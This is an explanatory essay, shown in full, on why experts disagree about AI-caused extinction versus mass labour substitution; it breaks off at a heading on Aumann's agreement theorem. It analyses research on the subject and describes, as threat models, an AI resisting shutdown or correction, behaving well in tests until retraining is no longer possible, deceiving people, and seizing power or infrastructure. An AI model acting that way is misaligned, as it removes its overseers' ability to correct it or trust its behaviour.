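# Extinction risk and economic substitution: why AI experts disagree and whether structured dialogue narrows the gap

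## The two positions and how they relate

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how its further development will affect humanity. Those who hold the extinction-risk position think that AI which humans cannot control has a substantial chance of causing human extinction, and often that it could do so within decades. Those who hold the economic-substitution position expect AI to do most economically useful human work soon. They think this is the change to prepare for, and they treat extinction as remote or secondary. Those who hold a third, normal-technology position expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly as electricity did and to remain a tool under human control.

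These worries are old. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930. Alan Turing asked in 1951 where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether people on opposite sides can shift each other's views. Judging those tests requires being clear about what each side claims, because the two main positions answer different questions and could both be true.

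### The extinction-risk position

The bluntest recent statement is *The problem* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted on its website in February 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on the technical side of the question for two decades. It regards extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Its research leadership puts the chance above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made the case again in a book that September. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's core claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

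Others who hold this position are less certain. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), puts the risk above 10% within the next decade, according to the economist Kaushik Basu's 2026 column *How to stop the AI apocalypse*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given 10% within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another, as quoted by MIRI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave no number in February 2026 when he warned of AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage". He also listed job losses among the technology's harms in the same remarks, which appear in Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech's AI race is like playing 'Russian roulette'* (2026).

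These figures are estimates of different things. MIRI's is conditional on governments doing little, Hubinger's covers ten years, and Hinton's higher one has no deadline and concerns an "existential threat", a term that many people use for outcomes short of everyone dying. Someone who expects governments to act, or the danger to arrive after those ten years, could accept both Hubinger's 10% and MIRI's 90% without contradiction.

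Much also depends on the meaning of "uncontrollable". An AI system is uncontrollable when it can get around nearly everything people do to correct its decisions, limit its reach or switch it off. It need not outperform people at every skill, only at those needed to evade control, and it need not have feelings or an urge to survive. Control also comes in degrees. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar intermediate stage, in which people can still notice and fix faults.

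Loss of control is different from misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and the main proponents of the normal-technology position, distinguish misuse from misalignment in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In misuse, the system does what a person with bad intentions wants, such as writing convincing phishing emails for a criminal. In misalignment, nobody intends harm, but the system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Only severe misalignment amounts to loss of control, which is the subject of the extinction-risk position.

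The distinction matters because some of the darkest forecasts involve misuse. Basu thinks it more realistic that a handful of super-rich people will use powerful AI to set up a global dictatorship than that AI agents will turn on their creators. In that scenario, the AI stays fully under human control. Terrorists who used an obedient AI to design a pandemic might kill everyone without any system escaping control, so an estimate of extinction "caused by AI" can be larger than an estimate of extinction caused by uncontrollable AI.

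### The economic-substitution position

Extinction is easy to define, but "most economically useful tasks" is harder. The closest thing to a standard wording is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

AI may outperform people at a job decades before it actually does that job, and the economic-substitution position concerns the work AI actually does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but they show that many people can use AI while it accounts for a small share of work.

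"Most" is ambiguous too. It could mean most tasks on a list, most hours worked or most wages paid, and the list of tasks can change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that once a machine takes over a task, the task gets cheap and people shift to other work, perhaps work that doesn't exist yet. On that reasoning, AI could do everything people did for pay in 2025 and still not do most of the work that is valuable by then. A forecaster who wants a checkable answer has to specify the list in advance.

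OpenAI itself has since come to use the term AGI more loosely. The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). On 3 September 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a product briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches, citing Axios. Although the charter's definition still stands, an announcement that AGI has arrived is therefore weak evidence of how much human work AI has taken over.

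The economic-substitution position includes two groups with almost opposite hopes. One group mainly argues that jobs and inequality deserve the attention that extinction now gets. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took this line on 2 November 2026 in an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick thinks people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but complains that if all the panic goes there, nobody will talk about anything else, including how policy might steer firms towards AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. This view about priorities, much more than any forecast, places Mollick in the economic-substitution position. Mollick doesn't predict mass replacement soon, arguing that jobs tend to evolve and that most of the chief executives Mollick talks to say they don't want pure automation.

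*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the replacement of workers and compares AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, and Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies living on AI revenue will lose that reason altogether. Their own material suggests, though, that politics could still affect who goes hungry after machines take over the work. It compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head, and finds that Oman cut child deaths dramatically while Equatorial Guinea did so very slowly.

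The other group welcomes full automation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call it both inevitable and desirable in their essay of 6 October 2025, *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, so they have a commercial stake in being right. They consider Mollick's choice between helping workers and replacing them a false one, because systems that fully replace human labour are so useful that they will come anyway. The only open question, they argue, is who hastens them. They expect full automation to bring huge material abundance and medical cures. They give no date, so their essay doesn't support the "soon" in the economic-substitution position.

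The company's launch also drew some of the sharper criticism from the other camp. Tamay Besiroglu, who announced it, had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied publicly to his announcement, "You are a traitor", Fortune reported. She saw the new venture as the opposite of keeping the world safe.

### Four combinations

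Whether AI takes over most work and whether humanity survives AI are separate questions. Someone holds each of the four possible combinations of yes-or-no answers.

Barnett and colleagues expect economic substitution without extinction. They think developers will make AI safer with each version, as engineers did with cars and planes. They reject the case for doom as untestable, though they give no probability of doom themselves.

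A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, argues that substitution and extinction will probably come together. It calls unemployment from AI and extinction from AI "basically the same issue" because if machines do everything better than people and want different things, people will lose income and influence to them and could also lose their lives. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes gives a reason to take this connection seriously. If AI replaced America's roughly three million truck drivers, they would find other work, as displaced workers have for centuries. To keep them permanently out of work, AI would also have to do whatever jobs they turned to next. Such an AI would be far more powerful than one that could only drive trucks, so anyone who forecasts lasting mass unemployment has already accepted one of the main premises of the case for extinction risk.

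MIRI's view fits a third combination, extinction before wide substitution, though this is an inference because MIRI makes no forecast about the labour market. It expects AI with human-level generality to turn quickly into superintelligence. If that happens, there may be no long period in which people live alongside AI that does most jobs, so a calm labour market would not mean that the risk of extinction is low.

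Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither outcome soon. They think large economic effects are decades away because firms and institutions change slowly, and that ordinary engineering methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes can keep AI under control. Their position overlaps with the others in ways that a four-way scheme doesn't show. Like Mollick, they rank inequality and job losses in particular occupations above catastrophe. Like Barnett and colleagues, they trust repeated testing to catch dangerous behaviour. They also concede that AI might one day do every task people do now, but deny that human labour would become superfluous. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI and society interact, whatever the particular effects turn out to be. This makes the thesis broader and harder to refute with any single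 event.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the position's claims. One is that advanced AI will spread slowly, which bears on substitution, and another is that control without alignment is enough, which bears on extinction. Refuting the first claim would not by itself refute the second.

People can agree about economic substitution and still disagree widely about extinction risk. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both give an 80% chance that, by some agreed date, AI will do most of the tasks that people are paid for today. Ana gives a 20% chance that AI will have caused human extinction by that date, and Ben gives 0.5%, so her estimate is forty times his.

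The totals don't even reveal which combination Ana has in mind. She may think that extinction can only follow substitution, or that it can only come first, and her two numbers fit either belief:

| By the agreed date | Ana, if extinction can only follow substitution | Ana, if extinction can only come first | Ben, if extinction can only follow substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, and humanity survives | 60% | 80% | 79.5% |
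| Substitution, then extinction | 20% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Extinction before wide substitution | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Neither | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If extinction can only come after AI does most of the work, Ana thinks a world that reaches that point has a one-in-four chance of extinction by the date (20 ÷ 80), while Ben thinks the chance is one in 160. If extinction can only come before then, Ana thinks people who live to see AI do most of the work are safe, at least until the date. The same 80% chance of wide automation can therefore have almost opposite implications, because automation could either lead to the danger or show that it has passed.

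Ben can also consider extinction unlikely without ignoring it. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.5% chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of 40 million lives. If he still wants governments to put jobs first, he needs a further reason, perhaps that nobody knows how to reduce the risk, or that he distrusts small probabilities for events without precedent. People who call extinction talk a distraction often conflate the question of what to expect with the question of what to prioritise.

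### Forecasts, cruxes and structured dialogue

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event defined tightly enough for others to check later. One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. A long record is better evidence, because about 80% of the events to which a good forecaster gives 80% should occur. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction. Ana gave humanity an 80% chance of surviving to the forecast date and Ben gave it 99.5%, so even if humanity survives, an onlooker should shift the odds towards Ben's figure by a factor of only about 1.24.

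People can also use the same number to express different kinds of doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast astronomers' estimate in early 2025 that an asteroid had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 with an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade. Whether the asteroid would hit was already determined, and better measurements settled the question, but no measurement will settle whether there will be a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor liken catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research might show that. Ana's 20% could mean that she gives the argument for doom a one-in-five chance of being sound, or that she is sure of the danger but thinks people will probably handle it. A good experiment might change her estimate a lot in the first case but barely at all in the second.

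Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The term comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran in the 2010s, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. For Ana, one might be whether AI will spend years in the middle ground that Barnett and colleagues describe, strong enough to misbehave seriously but too weak to win. How fast law firms adopt AI is unlikely to be a crux for her, because the answer might change her forecast about jobs without changing her forecast about extinction.

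In structured dialogue, people who disagree talk under set rules. For instance, each may have to restate the other's case to the other's satisfaction, or give probabilities instead of adjectives. Adversarial collaboration is a stricter form in which opponents agree in advance what evidence would change each person's view. One purpose of such rules is to keep the discussion on the actual disagreement. Without them, Ana and Ben could spend an afternoon discussing the future of work and agree on every point, while their estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of forty.

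## The reasoning from capable AI to extinction and to mass substitution of labour

Ana and Ben agree about work but not about extinction, so their reasoning must differ at some step. The arguments for extinction and for mass substitution of labour both start with developers building AI that can do what skilled people do. Each then needs further steps, and evidence for a step in one may be irrelevant to the other.

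### From capable AI to extinction

The extinction argument is about AI that makes plans and acts on them. A program that only sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased may make terrible mistakes, but it doesn't try to get around a doctor who overrules it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the kind of system that might try. It would outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It would also make plans to achieve its objectives, and know enough about the world to foresee how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

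A capable AI's objectives may differ from the ones its makers had in mind, partly because it is hard to state a wish completely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. With present methods, developers also don't set a system's objectives directly. They select systems that score well on measurable behaviour, without fully understanding the objectives that result.

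A mistaken objective would matter less if the system let people correct it. It might not, because very different goals give reasons to take the same intermediate steps, an idea called instrumental convergence. Whether its goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, a system will usually do better if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and keeps its present goal. A system that plans well enough will recognise that being switched off would hinder nearly any goal.

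A mathematical version of the argument starts with a system that can reach ten outcomes, one if someone switches it off and nine if it keeps running. If its ranking of the ten is random, there is a nine in ten chance that the top-ranked outcome requires it to keep running. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved a similar theorem, which says that for most goals the best strategy favours situations that leave more options open. Critics such as Thorstad and Tarsney, whose objection appears in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), reply that "most" depends entirely on how one assumes goals to be distributed. Developers don't choose goals at random, and if training reliably produces systems that stop when told, it hardly matters how many other possible goals would favour resisting shutdown.

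In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) also think that AI systems won't form goals at random, but they find this alarming. AI companies want artificial workers that promote their employer's success over long periods, and employers often conflict. Doing their job would bring such workers into conflict with some people. The theorem therefore supports the extinction argument less strongly than it first appears to, and much depends on what training instils.

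Correction could also fail without an open struggle. If a system can foresee that people will retrain it when it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer do so. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of safety, because an unsafe system with this strategy would also pass. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

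Engineers normally learn from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, they ground the aircraft, find the fault and change the design. But if the first serious AI failure leaves a system that nobody can stop, they won't get to fix the design and try again, so people who accept the earlier steps of the argument aren't much reassured by the good safety record of other technologies.

The argument needs a further step to reach extinction. Carlsmith suggests that AI might destroy people without hating them, because they threatened its plans or competed for resources, or that it might neglect the food, water and climate they need. Cappelen and colleagues describe futures in which AI takes over the Earth but leaves people in something like a wildlife refuge. Replying to critics, they doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. That is a reason to think people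 couldn't stop such systems from killing them, but it doesn't show that the systems would do so.

### Putting numbers on the steps

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that every premise is true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
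|---|---|---|
| Powerful, planning AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
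| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. The estimate covers any drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects, including some that people could survive, so it isn't strictly an estimate of extinction. It is also unstable, since low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood.

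Multiplying probabilities also turns small disagreements into large ones. Someone who assigns 76% to each of six premises ends up near Ana's 20%, while someone who assigns 41% to each ends up near Ben's 0.5%. Their estimates for any one premise differ by less than a factor of two, and neither has to find the other's estimate absurd.

A natural objection is that six premises are seldom all true. Carlsmith has some sympathy with it. He calls the whole picture "a very specific way things could go" and suspects that visions of this type are generally wrong. But splitting an argument into many premises can also make the estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so each added premise tends to lower the overall estimate. They may also judge a later premise without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. The next step is more plausible in a world where misaligned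 AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage than it seems today. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that.

As a check, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, which again gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). This adds little support for the estimate, because Carlsmith chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version.

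Pessimists also reply that survival, too, needs many things to go right. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five types, according to who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five. If it had a 70% chance of avoiding each, and these chances were independent, its chance of survival would be only about 17%. But they are unlikely to be independent, since a society competent enough to deal with one danger is more likely to deal with the others. Three of the five types also involve human misuse, so the combined risk would be a poor measure of the risk from AI that escapes control.

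Cappelen and colleagues argue that humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans such AI, its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. They think that 90% for every safeguard is unreasonably confident and that the risk is at least 5%. Their estimate covers thousands of years and includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so its closeness to Carlsmith's first figure is a coincidence.

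The pessimists' arithmetic and this version can be partly reconciled, because a safeguard that has to last must also succeed many times in a row. If human oversight had an independent 1% chance of failing fatally in each decade, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A forecaster who cares about the next thirty years can therefore give oversight much better odds than one who wants it to work for ever.

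Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises also covers only one route to permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this objection and proposes instead adding the probability of a permanent loss through a civilisation-scale catastrophe to the probability of a permanent loss without one. Carlsmith's premises leave out the possibility that people lose power gradually, without a trillion-dollar disaster.

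### From capable AI to mass substitution of labour

Economists usually analyse automation with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that people or machines can do and assumes that firms give a task to machines once machines do it more cheaply. To replace most labour, AI must be able to do most of these tasks, cost less than the people who do them now, and be adopted. People would end up without work only if they also failed to find enough other tasks.

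The effect on output depends on how much of the work still needs people. Suppose an economy has 100 workers spread evenly over ten tasks, and every product needs all ten in fixed proportions. If AI takes over nine of the tasks at no cost, all 100 workers move to the tenth, which only ten people did before, and output rises tenfold. Faster AI can't raise output any further, because the tenth task is now the bottleneck. The limit would be a hundredfold increase if AI did 99% of the work, and there would be no such limit if it did all of it.

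This example is stricter than the model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, where plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Their formula for total output Y, leaving aside differences in how important the tasks are, is

Y = (∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and σ measures how easily tasks stand in for one another. They keep σ below 1, so that every task remains essential. With 90% of tasks free and all labour moved to the rest, the formula limits output to 10^(1/(1−σ)) times its old level. That is tenfold when σ is close to zero, as in the example, but a hundredfold when σ is 0.5. Economists can therefore agree that there are bottlenecks and still disagree enormously about growth.

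All 100 workers in the example still have jobs, although AI does 90% of what they used to do. Since the AI is free and labour is the only thing in short supply, their wages rise too. So AI could do most of today's tasks without causing mass unemployment.

Much of the disagreement among economists is about which assumptions to use in the model. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1% in total. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% in total. Jones and Tonetti report these figures, which are now mainly of historical interest. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the range of published estimates to different assumptions, including how many tasks AI can do, how fast it spreads and whether it speeds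 up innovation.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy and food, and supplementary work that growth doesn't depend on, which might include literature and hospitality. As computing power grows without limit, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Wages stay above zero because a worker still saves the computing power that a machine would need for the same job. Average wages are even higher than before such AI existed, but they stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

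Mass substitution of labour could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least several thousand times the capacity of all the world's computers. But AI may need much less computation than a brain to do the same work, in which case substitution would happen sooner.

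Replies to Restrepo propose tasks that machines won't take over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if there is even one essential physical task that machines can't do at any cost, people remain necessary however much computing power there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking is the last weak link, because AI might do 99% of the work but people would still have to verify the results.

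Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the effect of such weak links. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in the American private business sector up to 2023 would not have happened. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, so that date only shows roughly when the model breaks down.

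These numbers are tentative, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic", and because their paper is still changing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay from 11 March, quotes the paper as putting output 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. The dates above come from the version of 29 March. Other models have their own simplifications. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a single number that stays constant over time for how well human and AI labour complement each other, and it leaves out regulations that might protect some jobs.

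### Where the two arguments meet and part

Carlsmith's first two premises, that powerful AI becomes affordable and that people have strong reasons to build it, are close to the premises of the substitution argument. Someone who is certain of both but accepts Carlsmith's other four probabilities gets 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 10%. So certainty that AI will transform the economy would only roughly double Carlsmith's original 5%. Most of the room for disagreement is about what happens after people build powerful AI.

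The two arguments do not depend equally on the premises they share. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentive to build planning systems, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do the work instead. Such tools could replace a great deal of labour without having plans that people might interfere with.

The speed of deployment matters to both arguments. If firms adopt AI slowly, mass substitution comes later almost by definition, but the effect on extinction risk is less clear. Blake Richards and co-authors, whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argue that even a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the economy was fully automated, and so would want to preserve them. On this view, slow adoption protects people for longer. Carlsmith similarly notes that AI could take over automated factories and laboratories more easily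 than ones that need human staff.

Swoboda and colleagues don't think this dependence would protect people for long, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and persuade or deceive people into helping it. AI could also be dangerous before it is widely adopted. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, since damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use AI that is superb at software but useless at most jobs to hack a virology laboratory. Although that would be misuse, it shows why a forecast of slow growth is poor evidence of safety.

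People also disagree about whether a system must be controllable to be useful. Barnett and colleagues expect safety to improve with each version. Carlsmith partly agrees, giving the third premise 40% in the expectation that testing, liability and public anger will keep many unsafe systems off the market. But a system can reach the market if it merely looks safe to the people who deploy it, and much of the harm may fall on others. Cappelen and colleagues add that developers may be able to gain a lot of capability by giving up a little control, and will be tempted to do so repeatedly.

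Economists can see human checking of AI's work as a bottleneck on growth, but people worried about extinction see it as a safeguard. A firm that stops checking removes both the bottleneck and the safeguard. If competition pushes firms to do this, faster growth would be a reason to worry more about control of AI.

A final question is whether people could recover from a failure. Swoboda and colleagues examine what they call the checkpoints argument, which holds that humanity will have many chances to intervene before AI could destroy it. Steven Pinker argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, the answer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once said that people would notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are useful checkpoints before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they doubt the later ones, because a superintelligence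 by definition outthinks people in nearly every domain. Their reply is strong for superintelligence but much weaker for the less capable systems that Carlsmith has in mind.

For those systems, the outcome depends heavily on how people react to early accidents. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and people might then contain them and tighten the rules. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith gives a 60% chance that failures on that scale would stop short of permanent disempowerment. Correction could fail if AI improved too quickly or if careful developers lost out to careless ones.

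Cappelen and colleagues review a mixed historical record. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant injured nobody but set back nuclear power in the United States, whereas air pollution kills about seven million people a year without a general ban on its sources. They also describe a scenario in which a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Two people could agree on every technical detail of this scenario and still disagree about whether the near miss would have been enough of a warning.

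### When substitution itself erodes control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI that replaces workers could lead to AI escaping human control, without any system rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well at present, they say, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative.

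Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most people no longer get money from wages, and firms have less reason to produce what those people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Drago and Laine draw the same conclusion from oil states.

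Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it, because the pressures reinforce each other. Voters could try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence the law and public opinion, which would let them earn still more. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Even brutal regimes in the past depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic needs. A state with AI workers and soldiers might not depend on its people in this way.

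In the paper's milder outcome, people remain rich, perhaps through a universal basic income, but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The paper includes a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages in the early years would not be evidence against the argument, so it would be hard to test before wages collapse.

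Every AI system on this route might do exactly what its owner asked, so the route doesn't require instrumental convergence or hidden goals. Someone like Ben, who thinks developers will solve the technical problem of controlling AI, could therefore still take it seriously. The systems wouldn't evade their operators, but people as a whole would no longer be able to change course. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats this as a kind of lost control, alongside three that Bales described in 2024, in which AI dominates people, makes them unable to get what they want, or simply plays the key role in deciding humanity's future.

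*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and others who describe gradual scenarios, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long stall would give institutions time to adapt. This objection also applies to sudden takeover and to Restrepo's full automation, so it gives no special reason to doubt the gradual scenarios.

A fall in labour's share of income needn't make anyone poor. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before even as labour's share vanishes, and people can also receive income from shares, pensions or the state. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that doesn't need its citizens may not keep paying them. The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests that such governments can choose to support their citizens, but not that they will reliably do so.

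The last step, from disempowerment to extinction, is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues make a much stronger case that people could lose influence than that they would die out, and say only that permanent disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". Poverty and powerlessness have seldom killed whole populations, and everyone would die only if governments and owners everywhere let it happen.

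Present-day evidence can't settle much of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, looked for signs that people were losing their grip on reality, their values or their actions. According to the study, deferring to an AI system isn't disempowering in itself, and the scenario in Kulveit and colleagues' paper is more permanent and pervasive than anything it measured. Such patterns could matter if teams that rely on AI in this way outcompete people who don't, but finding the patterns in conversations doesn't show that those teams will outcompete others.

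*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) suggests that thinking in this way could reconcile the opposing camps. It contrasts a decisive takeover with an accumulation of smaller harms that weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. This gives people who worry about jobs and people who worry about extinction some common projects, such as keeping institutions resilient. But they would still have to agree on how likely the harms are to accumulate that far, and the argument gives Ben no particular reason to raise his 0.5%.

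### Is talk of extinction a distraction?

Some critics object to discussing extinction risk because, they say, it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. They usually mention bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called warnings about extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar case. Only some of the critics, like Mollick, worry mainly about work, so the distraction argument doesn't by itself support the economic-substitution position.

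Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument to test it. Its first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these four effects distract from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

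Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the worry, which is a simpler explanation. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, as executives are in other industries, but tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Politicians have also addressed current problems. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

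Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence largely fails to support the distraction argument, but they acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with discrimination but do little about extinction, and money spent on one problem isn't available for the other.

Their own case rests on only a handful of examples, mostly American and from 2023 and 2024. It also cites evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as worry about extinction spread, but that interest might have grown faster if extinction hadn't competed for attention. Researchers have since tested part of the claim by experiment, which is a better method. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which took a side in the dispute when it called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

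A related argument is that, although AI could be an existential danger, there is little need to study takeovers, because any such disaster would depend on human failings such as carelessness or greed, which society has good reasons to tackle anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the same is true of any technology, and the argument gives no guidance. To find out which failings would matter most, someone would have to study how a takeover could happen.

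Even if concern about extinction distracts from job losses, that doesn't change the probability of extinction. Concern about jobs could also distract from extinction. Choosing between these two complaints requires knowing how large each danger is and how much extra attention would reduce it, and arguing about distraction doesn't establish either.

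## Why well-informed people can keep disagreeing

Some people disagree about AI because they haven't heard the other side's arguments. In a survey of 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. It is harder to explain why people who know the arguments well, and who know that equally clever people reject them, don't move closer to agreement, even though a well-known theorem implies they should.

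### Aumann's agreement theorem

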